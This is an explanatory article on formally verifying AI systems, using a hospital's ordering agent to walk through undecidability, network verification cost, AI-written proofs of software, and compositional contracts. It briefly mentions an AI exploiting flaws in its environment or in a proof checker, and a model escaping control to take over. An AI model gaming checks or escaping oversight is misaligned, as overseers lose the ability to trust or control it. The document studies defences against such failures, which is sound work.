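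Even then, the check is infeasible for a language model. Suppose every prompt has exactly 100 tokens (words or word fragments), about the length of a short paragraph, and the vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible prompts. A computer that checked a billion prompts a second would need more than 10^453 years to check them all.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that such a check is intractable, and that a system whose alignment is decidable may still be misaligned. They suggest filtering as a less demanding alternative, in which the judge inspects each output as the model produces it and the system substitutes an approved default whenever the judge rejects it. This takes one check per output, but someone still has to write the judge.

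Another proposal is a reward that falls over time, so that continuing eventually loses more reward than any result could earn. This guarantees halting only if the system maximises that reward, which is the kind of claim a verifier would have to establish. A counter outside the model can stop it regardless of what it maximises.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies that finite systems do not escape undecidability. It relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. First-order logic is the logic of "for every object" and "there is an object", and a finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them.

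The proof represents a machine's run as a grid, with a row for each step and a column for each cell of the tape. A logical statement can require the first row to show the machine's starting position, each later row to follow from the previous one by the machine's rules, and some row to show the machine halting. A finite grid satisfies this statement exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could decide whether the statement's negation holds in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

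Gumbau Mezquita treats the finite structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can always decide whether an AI system is safe on all of them. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that exhaustive search can decide safety on any one fixed finite structure. That is enough for Melo and colleagues, who consider a fixed network with inputs of fixed length. The remaining dispute is whether an AI system needs the broader guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI does, because it may modify itself into a configuration that nobody has checked.

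The hospital's agent runs on known hardware and cannot rewrite itself, so Melo and colleagues have the stronger argument for this system, and the main obstacle is the 10^470 prompts. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also does not rule out proving particular statements for every finite size. The proof of the spending rule does not depend on the number of items in the catalogue or orders in a day, so it holds for any number of either.

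### The cost of verifying a network

A method cleverer than trying every input might verify many networks quickly, but probably no method is quick on all of them. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a given input makes the network violate the property, but nobody knows a method that always finds such an input quickly when one exists, and most computer scientists believe there is no such method.

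These networks consist of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "x and y", while 1 − x computes "not x". Combining these operations gives a network whose output can reach 1 exactly when a chosen logic puzzle has a solution, though handling inputs between 0 and 1 takes some extra units. A verifier that was always quick would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

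*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the same difficulty from the verifier's side. Each ReLU unit is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, so a straightforward method may have to consider both cases for every unit. With 300 units, that makes 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. Yet Katz and colleagues used their Reluplex algorithm to prove several properties of networks intended for use aboard aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. The algorithm delays splitting a unit into its two cases, and often never needs to split it. NP-completeness describes the hardest networks of a given size, and useful networks may be much easier to verify.

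This is a reason to be careful with sweeping conclusions from worst-case results. Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that verifying the safety of an AI policy is coNP-complete even if the policy is allowed some errors. (coNP is the counterpart of NP for proving that no violation exists.) Yao also argues that a safety-critical AI system is logically impossible because engineers cannot list every way it might fail. But a proof that covers all inputs doesn't need such a list.

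Language models are harder still. They use the transformer design, in which an operation called attention scores the other positions in the text and draws information from them. Practical models use a function called softmax to blend information from many positions. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) explains that softmax is difficult to analyse because it uses exponential functions. Theorists often study "unique hard attention" instead, which reads only the position with the highest score.

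*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether one of these simplified transformers accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete. This is one of the most basic questions about a transformer, and if "accept" stands for "leak a patient record", a verifier has to answer it to establish the records rule. In the worst case, the verifier needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and under standard assumptions its running time grows doubly exponentially.

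This is because a small transformer can check a very long count. Attention can compare each number in a list with the previous one and confirm that it is larger by exactly 1. The transformer can also treat its input as a table and compare each entry with the one above it, which is enough to check the complete run of a machine with an exponentially long tape. Bergsträßer and colleagues use these checks to construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, this is more than 10^308 symbols.

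No real model reads inputs of that length. If the inputs have a modest maximum length, a single run of the model can confirm that an input causes a violation, so the search for violations is back in NP. Bergsträßer and colleagues also suggest looking for classes of transformers that may be easier to verify because they cannot encode such large counters.

For now, though, they think that verification tools that handle simpler networks largely cannot handle transformers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise reports that researchers have done little work on transformers.

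### Choosing what to give up

Agarwal (2026) brings these results together in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*. Agarwal assumes for the sake of argument that alignment has a precise definition, and asks whether any procedure could certify it. The May 2026 revision contains two impossibility theorems.

The first limit is computational. Deciding a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) for feedforward networks, and the problem is undecidable for systems that can run any program. Agarwal notes that a language model with a fixed context length is not such a system. It can receive only finitely many different inputs, so the undecidability result does not apply to it.

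The other theorem concerns evidence. It assumes that the possible inputs are unlimited and that the verifier evaluates the system on only finitely many of them. It also assumes that for any system and any finite set of inputs, some other system behaves identically on that set and differently elsewhere. Suppose the hospital tests an agent on a million messages and certifies it. Another possible agent gives the same responses to all of those messages but sends out a patient record in response to a message that nobody tried. The hospital would have the same evidence about both agents, so it would have to certify both or neither.

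This proof counts only the inputs on which the verifier runs the system. A verifier that reasons about the code, as in the proof of the spending rule, has no such limit.

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, presented a "trilemma" in which a verification procedure can have any two of soundness, generality and tractability, but not all three. Tractability meant that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Generality required both that the procedure certify every aligned system and that the certificate cover every input.

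The first version supported the trilemma with a third argument, which is much weaker. Rearranging a network's hidden units and adjusting the connections to match leaves its outputs unchanged. Agarwal argued that the two networks could still differ in alignment, so a verifier that treats them alike must be wrong about one. But the trilemma assumes that alignment depends only on what a system computes, so two networks with identical outputs on every input cannot differ in alignment. Most of the supporting examples concern systems that behave alike in training but differently elsewhere, so they do not show that networks with identical outputs can differ in alignment.

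"Generality" combines two demands that are worth separating, because dropping one has very different effects from dropping the other. The revised version replaces generality with completeness. If coverage of all inputs counts as a separate demand, the hospital has four options.

| Demand dropped | What becomes possible | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tractability | Exact answers about networks of moderate size | Running time can grow exponentially, and for arbitrary programs even unlimited time is not enough |
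| Completeness | Fast proofs that cover every input | The verifier rejects some systems that are safe |
| Coverage of all inputs | Proofs for a stated range of inputs | The proof does not apply outside the range |
| Soundness | Quick scores, or statistical bounds from random tests | Some unsafe systems pass |

Agarwal notes that verification remains NP-complete for ReLU networks even when the inputs lie within fixed bounds, so restricting the inputs does not by itself make it fast. The paper's example of a fast, sound procedure for bounded inputs works only because it also fixes the size of the network. For larger networks, a fast verifier will usually have to reject some safe networks.

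Scores and statistical bounds are useful if nobody mistakes them for certificates. Agarwal gives the example of a reward model, a network trained on human preferences, which can rate any output quickly but may rate a bad one highly. If the hospital's judges approved all 4,606 simulated days, that would give a statistical bound, but it would apply only if real days resemble the simulated ones.

For the spending rule, completeness is the easiest requirement to give up. The hospital's engineers need to verify only the ordering software, not every program someone might give them. They can design that software to be easy to verify, but the simple design will sometimes refuse an order that the rule permits. If the ledger shows 9,800 dollars but discounts have kept actual spending to 9,300, the software refuses a 500-dollar order even though the purchase would stay within the hospital's limit.

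This solution does not work for some questions, such as whether the agent's stock reports are truthful, because the answer depends on the network itself. To say anything rigorous about the network, the hospital will probably have to restrict the inputs it considers or accept a probability instead of a proof.

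## Proving properties of the software and of the network

The hospital's agent has two kinds of parts, which need different proofs. The ordering software is an ordinary program that programmers wrote step by step. The language model is a trained network, a very long list of numbers called weights that a training process adjusted until the outputs looked right. During 2026, proofs about ordinary programs became much easier to produce, but proofs about networks still cover only properties much simpler than any in the hospital's rules.

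### From the ledger to the machine code

The invariant proof for the spending rule treated the ledger total L as a number that only the ordering software changes. In a real computer, L is a few bytes of memory. Suppose the software copies each supplier's message into a space of 256 bytes, and L sits just after that space. A 264-byte message runs past the end and overwrites L. If it overwrites L with zeros, the agent can spend another 10,000 dollars. The compiled program then no longer follows the algorithm, even though the algorithm is still correct.

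This sort of fault matters more when the software is part of the environment where an AI agent runs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because agents might try to exploit vulnerabilities in their environments.

Engineers have long known how to exclude such faults, but it takes a lot of work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of code. At the same rate, a proof for the hospital's ordering software would take 4.6 person-years if the software had 2,000 lines.

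Language models suit this work because their mistakes do little harm. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). Early attempts still needed a lot of steering. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the coding agent Claude Code completed many complex proof steps independently but needed an expert as "project manager".

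Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker. The fault repaired in Lean's kernel in July 2026 suggests that his claim is a little too strong. An accidental error is very unlikely to trigger such a fault, but an AI model that keeps searching for anything the checker will accept might find one.

The nearest recent comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents to prove a theorem about the entire xv6 kernel. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework from scratch. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. Nobody has to read the proof, because the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checks it.

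The xv6 proof covers the bytes of the compiled kernel, so the compiler need not be trusted. The proof relies on Rocq, a model of the RISC-V processor and its devices, and an assumption about the order in which processors see each other's changes to memory. The researchers caution that they proved one precise theorem, not that xv6 is "correct or bug-free".

### No crashes in 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the same idea to software already in use. Working with Theorem, a formal-methods company, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each fuzz test is a short program that passes its input to some of a library's functions.

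Claude's proofs cover every input up to a size limit rather than a sample. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

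The existing tests made formal verification possible at scale because they already defined which functions to call and what counts as a failure. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, which Claude then proved. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions.

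The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. This is the same type of fault as the hospital's overwritten ledger. Proving is a good way to find such bugs because an attempt to prove a false statement gets stuck, often at the place where the code is wrong.

The theorems apply to the functions that the tests call, in single-threaded programs, on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. Most servers use x86 processors, which run different machine code, so a hospital with ordinary servers would need new proofs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a first step, a machine-checked proof that covers a Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program from start to finish. The security firm Zellic believes it is the first published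 proof of this kind.

A no-crash theorem also leaves out most of what the hospital cares about. If a programmer typed 100,000 instead of 10,000, the ordering software would run without crashing and let the agent spend ten times the limit. The hospital needs the invariant proof to rule out the wrong limit and a memory-safety proof to rule out the overwritten ledger. Ideally, it would prove directly that the compiled program obeys the spending rule. Claude did prove one property of this more demanding type, that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard RFC 1950.

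### Security proofs for Signal

Google DeepMind also tried to prove more than the absence of crashes. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Code's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the total at about 6.5 million lines. The proofs cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library.

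Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents wrote the proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code base. DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code, and both times the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is useful evidence about the specification as well as the agents, because the buggy code would have satisfied a vacuous specification.

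Other researchers have verified some of the same software at the level of source code. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, which constructed a new proof of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library used in Signal, without changing any executable code. It also verified the portable version of a ChaCha20 cipher implementation, but not the versions that use special processor instructions for speed. Each proof took hours, measured from when the function contracts and a trusted library of basic facts were in place.

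### Who writes the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, specifications account for more of the remaining work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked an AI model to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are faults that depend on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus think the bugs are real and the method is excellent for finding them, but they deny that it shows the code is correct, because a proof about a Lean description of a program covers only that description.

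Proofs about compiled code avoid this gap, but they still depend on somebody choosing the right theorem, even when much of the work is automated. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes Solidus, a verified compiler for Solidity, which is a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. No human read or wrote a line of Solidus. However, Solidity had no formal definition for the proof to refer to, so the project had to write one, and Paradigm expects that it still has gaps.

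Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, divided the work differently. Agents built the proofs for parts of a data-compression library over 1,595 sessions, while people kept authority over the models and specifications. The hospital would benefit from the same arrangement. An AI model can draft formulas, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are usually grammatical but often wrong in meaning. The first version of the hospital's stop rule had this fault.

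Some researchers want to extend these proofs to the infrastructure on which AI runs. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a RAND study by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving that examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure this infrastructure. RAND also funds a practical trial. In Galois' *High Voltage*, the companies Galois and Math, Inc. set out to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel, the part of WireGuard that two computers use to agree on an encrypted connection. The forum post *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* gives a more speculative reason for such work, which is that a well-hardened power grid might make it harder for a model that had escaped its developer's control to take over.

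### Bounding a small network by hand

A program verified to run a network correctly can still return a bad decision if the network's weights produce one. To prove something about the decisions, a verifier has to reason about the weights.

Suppose the hospital uses a small network to decide how many spare gloves to keep. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are this week's and last week's glove use as fractions of the most the hospital could use, so each lies between 0 and 1. The network has two ReLU units:

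h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is the spare stock, in thousands of boxes. The storeroom holds 1,500 boxes, so the hospital wants a proof that y ≤ 1.5 for every input.

Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper bound through each operation.

1. x₁ − x₂ is largest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and smallest when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so it lies between −1 and 1. The same bounds hold for x₂ − x₁.
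2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Adding the bounds puts y between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is sound, since no input gives a higher value, but it is above 1.5, so the verifier cannot certify the network. In fact y never exceeds 1. The first unit reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The bound is too high because step 3 adds the two maxima, which no single input can produce together.

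Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ ≥ x₁, the first unit outputs zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Every input falls under one of these cases, so this proves the hospital's property, y ≤ 1. In the first case, the verifier must still apply the condition x₁ ≥ x₂ when it reaches the second unit, or it will again allow h₂ to be as large as 1.

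Splitting the inputs also works, and needs only plain intervals. Cutting each input's range at 0.5 makes four boxes. If both inputs lie in the same half, they differ by at most 0.5, so each unit outputs at most 0.5 and y ≤ 1. If they lie in different halves, one unit outputs zero and the other at most 1, so again y ≤ 1.

A better bound on each unit can make splitting unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 1. So ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, and therefore

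y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the linear bound, unlike the intervals, preserves how each unit depends on them. In larger networks, linear bounds also become loose, because each unit adds a gap between the line and the true curve, and later layers can magnify these gaps. Many verifiers therefore compute linear bounds, split a unit or an input if the bounds are too loose to settle the question, and repeat. Each split can double the number of cases, so verification can take exponential time in the worst case.

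### The size of the networks and of the claims

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives verifiers a shared set of networks and properties, with a time limit for each. A tool called α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, had the highest total score every year from 2021 to 2025. The competition's benchmarks have included very different networks:

| Network | Size | Property |
| --- | --- | --- |
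| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 inputs, 300 ReLU units | If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (the lowest score wins) |
| Small vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | Slight changes to an image's pixels do not change its class |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | About 138 million weights | Slight changes to an image's pixels do not change its class |

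Verifiers are further from handling language models than they may appear from the last row, because the difficulty of a proof depends on the size of the region it covers as well as the size of the network. The ACAS Xu property covers a large range of flight situations, which is possible because the network has five inputs with clear meanings. Each image property covers only the immediate neighbourhood of one picture.

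VGG-16 takes 150,528 numbers as input. A proof that lets each number vary by one brightness level out of 255 in either direction covers less than one part in 10^300,000 of all possible inputs. This fraction makes the proof look worse than it is, because most of the other inputs are meaningless static. But a second photograph of the same object from a slightly different angle would almost certainly fall outside the region the proof covers.

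Since these proofs take a lot of work, it makes sense to focus on the errors that matter most. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) introduces ViTaX, which lets a user name a dangerous wrong answer and proves how well the network's decision resists changing to it. If a hospital used a neural network to read delivery labels, confusing two brands of gloves would be a nuisance, but confusing saline with potassium chloride could kill a patient. A proof about the saline error would be useful even if the network could still mix up the gloves.

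### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove claims about all of a network's inputs by first understanding the network. They used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned. A correct explanation of the algorithm should let a proof skip most of the cases. For example, if we know that y is the difference between x₁ and x₂, we can find its maximum without checking every pair of values.

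"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. With four numbers, each from a range of 64, the simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The networks worked by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attended to. One of the shorter proofs uses this to show that lists with at most three different numbers include the worst cases, which reduces the number of combinations to examine to the order of 64³, or about 262,000. This proof gives a lower bound on accuracy over all possible lists.

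The researchers created 102 such proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. This part looks like noise and probably mostly cancels out, but a proof has to assume the worst case for each piece. As with the two maxima in the interval calculation, the proof adds up these worst cases even if they cannot all happen together.

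*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross, 2024) extended the method to networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. The proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful guarantee on their own. The proofs are therefore a demanding test of any explanation of how a network works, and this may turn out to be their main use.

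These methods are still very far from verifying language models. Making an exhaustive check three times faster doesn't help when there are 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Machine-written proofs have got much further in Anthropic's work on the 123 libraries, which Gross and Agrawal also co-authored. Programmers divide a library into functions that each have a purpose, and a proof can follow the same divisions. A trained network may have no such divisions, and if it does, somebody has to discover them before a proof can use them.

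### No formula for honesty

Even with faster verifiers, the hospital could not verify that the agent's stock reports are honest. A verifier needs a formula, such as "y ≤ 1.5" or "the class does not change", which are both about a network's outputs. Honesty is about whether a model reports what it believes, so the formula would be something like "for every input x, report(x) = belief(x)". The report is easy to read from the output, but nobody knows how to define belief(x) in terms of the network's weights and the intermediate numbers it computes.

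Researchers train probes, small classifiers that take those intermediate numbers and estimate whether the model treats a statement as true. One could replace belief(x) with a probe and try to prove that the reports always agree with it. If the probe tracks something else, such as whether a statement sounds plausible to people, the proof would still be valid, but it would not show that the reports match what the model treats as true.

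The hospital can often avoid the problem by requiring accuracy instead of honesty. The ordering software could copy each stock count from the database into the report, and a proof about that software would show that the reported counts always match the database, whatever the model believes. This doesn't work when the finance office asks the agent why it chose a particular supplier, because no database contains the answer.

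## Combining proofs about parts into a proof about the whole

Suppose the hospital's pharmacy gets its own ordering agent and software, and both agents pay from the same account. Engineers have proved that each agent spends at most 6,000 dollars a day. Both proofs are correct, but together the agents can spend 12,000 dollars, which exceeds the hospital's limit of 10,000.

The engineers could verify the pair as one large program, but this soon takes too much computation as programs are added, because the numbers of states multiply. If each program has 1,000 states, two programs have up to a million joint states and ten have up to 10^30. Compositional verification instead proves something about each program separately and then shows that these results together imply the rule for the whole system.

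For the two agents, it is enough to change the limits. Give the ward agent a share of 6,000 dollars and the pharmacy agent a share of 4,000, and let S₁ and S₂ be their ledger totals for the day. One invariant proof shows that S₁ ≤ 6,000 and another that S₂ ≤ 4,000. As before, suppose that no supplier charges more than the recorded price and nobody else spends from the account. Then

A ≤ S₁ + S₂ ≤ 6,000 + 4,000 = 10,000.

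Fixed shares can leave part of the budget unused. If the wards need only 2,000 dollars of supplies one day, the pharmacy agent still has to stop at 4,000. A single gate that checks every order against the total would avoid this. Ciliberto and colleagues use such a gate. Their agent can divide a budget into payments of any size if it proves that each payment, including possible fees, stays within the total. However, they develop the method for one agent under one contract, and two agents with separate software need some way to rely on each other.

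### Contracts and the basic rule

The usual notation for a contract is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which means that any system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. The basic assume-guarantee rule is:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

Here "true" means that the component needs no assumption, and M₁ ‖ M₂ means the two components running together. This proof rule can remove one of the assumptions from the original proof of the spending rule. In this example, M₁ is the ordering software, P is the spending rule, and A is the statement "no supplier receives more than the recorded price". M₂ is a payment program that checks every invoice and rejects any above the recorded price.

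1. Prove that the ordering software keeps the spending rule if A holds. The original invariant proof does this.
2. Prove that the payment program makes A true whatever invoices arrive.
3. Conclude that the two programs together keep the spending rule, even if a supplier sends inflated invoices.

The proviso that nobody else spends from the account remains until some other component, such as the bank's access controls, guarantees it.

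What a contract assumes affects which behaviour it forbids. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. Its contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A customer's refund request belongs in the guarantee, as a trigger that creates an obligation. If the contract assumed a request instead, the agent could send money to customers who had never asked for it and still satisfy the contract.

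The assumptions also have to be compatible. Gopinath describes a system that guarantees an operator can always revoke an agent's authority, but has an interface rule that lets the agent remove every means of revoking it. Even compatible assumptions may be false of the real system, so someone still has to check them against it.

### Promises that depend on each other

The basic rule needs at least one component that keeps its promise unconditionally. Suppose instead that the two ordering agents exchange notes about stock. Neither can open the patient database, and each writes its notes using only the catalogue and the notes it has received. The ward agent will never send a patient record as long as the pharmacy agent has not sent it one, and vice versa, so each promise depends on the other.

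A circular rule covers this case. Let G₁(t) mean that the ward agent has sent no patient record up to and including step t, and let G₂(t) mean the same for the pharmacy agent.

- Start: G₁(0) and G₂(0) hold, because neither agent has sent anything.
- Ward agent's contract: if G₂(t) holds, then G₁(t + 1) holds.
- Pharmacy agent's contract: if G₁(t) holds, then G₂(t + 1) holds.
- Conclusion: G₁(t) and G₂(t) hold for every t.

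The proof is by induction. Both promises hold at step 0, and if both hold up to step t, the contracts guarantee that they hold at step t + 1. The argument isn't circular because each promise depends only on what the other agent did earlier. Equivalently, if a leak ever occurred, there would be a first step at which it did. Both agents would have kept their promises before that step, so the contracts rule out the leak.

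The proof needs the starting line because, as Gopinath warns, contracts that depend on each other are circular unless someone has established that they hold at the start. It also needs the one-step delay. If the ward agent's contract were only "if G₂(t), then G₁(t)", and the pharmacy agent's were the reverse, both agents could leak a record at step 1 and still satisfy their contracts.

A similar fault can break the spending rule. Suppose the agents share the full limit of 10,000 dollars, and their total stands at 9,000. At the same moment, each checks an order for 800 dollars and finds that the new total would be 9,800. Both orders go out and the total reaches 10,600. Each check correctly counted the orders already recorded but missed the one the other agent was placing in the same step. To prevent this, the software has to lock the ledger while it checks and places an order.

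Circular contracts can also permit useful behaviour that separate checks would forbid. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. At the hospital, choosing 1 could mean placing a 6,000-dollar order. If each agent may choose 1 only when this is safe whatever the other does, neither may ever choose it. But if the pharmacy agent promises always to choose 0, the ward agent can safely choose 1. The method, which covers only safety properties, lets agents make promises that depend on each other and certifies the whole set at once by checking that no combination of permitted actions can break any promise.

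For liveness properties, circular reasoning can fail. Suppose the ward agent promises to order saline eventually if the pharmacy agent eventually confirms that it has none to spare. The pharmacy agent promises to confirm this eventually if the ward agent eventually orders. Both agents can wait forever without breaking either promise. Induction cannot rule this out, because there is no first step at which either agent breaks its promise.

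Adding a deadline is not enough, because if each agent promises to act within an hour of the other, both can still wait forever. The hospital has to remove the circular dependency, for example by requiring the pharmacy agent to reply within an hour of the ward's request whether or not the ward agent has ordered. The pharmacy agent's promise then no longer depends on the ward agent, so the basic rule applies.

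### An aircraft that steers by camera

The basic rule is especially attractive when one component is a neural network too large to verify. The best-developed example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. An ordinary controller uses these estimates to steer left, right or straight ahead. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the line and never to turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

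No existing verifier could prove this directly. A proof would need the network and a mathematical description of every image the camera might produce, in any weather and light. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues therefore replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities (*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, 2023). They divided the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three, and used 11,108 labelled images to count how often the network confused one range with another.

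| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Adding a similar table for position turns the whole system into a small model with known probabilities at every step, so a program can calculate the chance of an error. In the model, an aircraft that is on the centre line and heading straight has a 26.6% chance of turning right at the next step because of mistaken estimates. It then has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes it past 35 degrees. The chance of both mistakes is about 1%. The model's size depends on the number of ranges, not on the size of the network, so the method would work equally well for a much larger network.

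Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that rejects an image if the network's internal activity matches patterns that had accompanied large errors. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. On those images, the network chose the right range for position 65.8% of the time, up from 62.4%, and for heading 76.0%, up from 70.0%. The calculated chance of breaking either rule also fell.

After a rejection the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The model treats each picture as an independent draw, which puts the chance of ten rejections in a row at about 3 in 100 million. The chance on a real taxiway is probably much higher, since a patch of fog could spoil all ten pictures.

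The probabilities are also only estimates from a sample. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to allow for this, but within a two-hour limit they could do so only for runs of up to four steps. More importantly, the method assumes that the images are representative and that conditions do not change.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changing light. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They built a separate table of probabilities for each kind of light, and calculated the chance that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line during two stretches of 20 steps each. The figures below are the worst case when the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting on the line and heading straight.

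| Light in the two stretches | Chance of an error |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table's figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. A regulator who saw only that figure would not learn that the system works fairly well in daylight but is unusable at night.

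Watson and colleagues also give a contract-like rule for joining stretches of time. Let φ be a condition on where the aircraft is likely to be. Suppose any stretch that starts with φ true fails with probability at most ε, and that if it doesn't fail, φ is true again at the end. Then the probability of a failure anywhere in k consecutive stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. If ε is 1%, that is at most 9.6% for ten stretches. The light can change between stretches in any order, as long as these assumptions hold for every kind of stretch.

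A probability is of little use if someone deliberately paints misleading lines on the taxiway. To get a guarantee that doesn't depend on the images, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, assumed that the network could return any estimate at any time. In the basic rule, M₁ is the controller together with the aircraft's motion, and M₂ is the camera together with the network. The researchers first confirmed that M₁ is safe when every estimate is correct, then had a program derive the assumption A that M₁ needs.

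The program starts from the states in which the aircraft has broken a rule, works backwards to find which estimates could lead there, and forbids those estimates. The result is the weakest assumption about the camera and network that guarantees the aircraft's safety, so any camera and network that violate it can make the aircraft break a rule.

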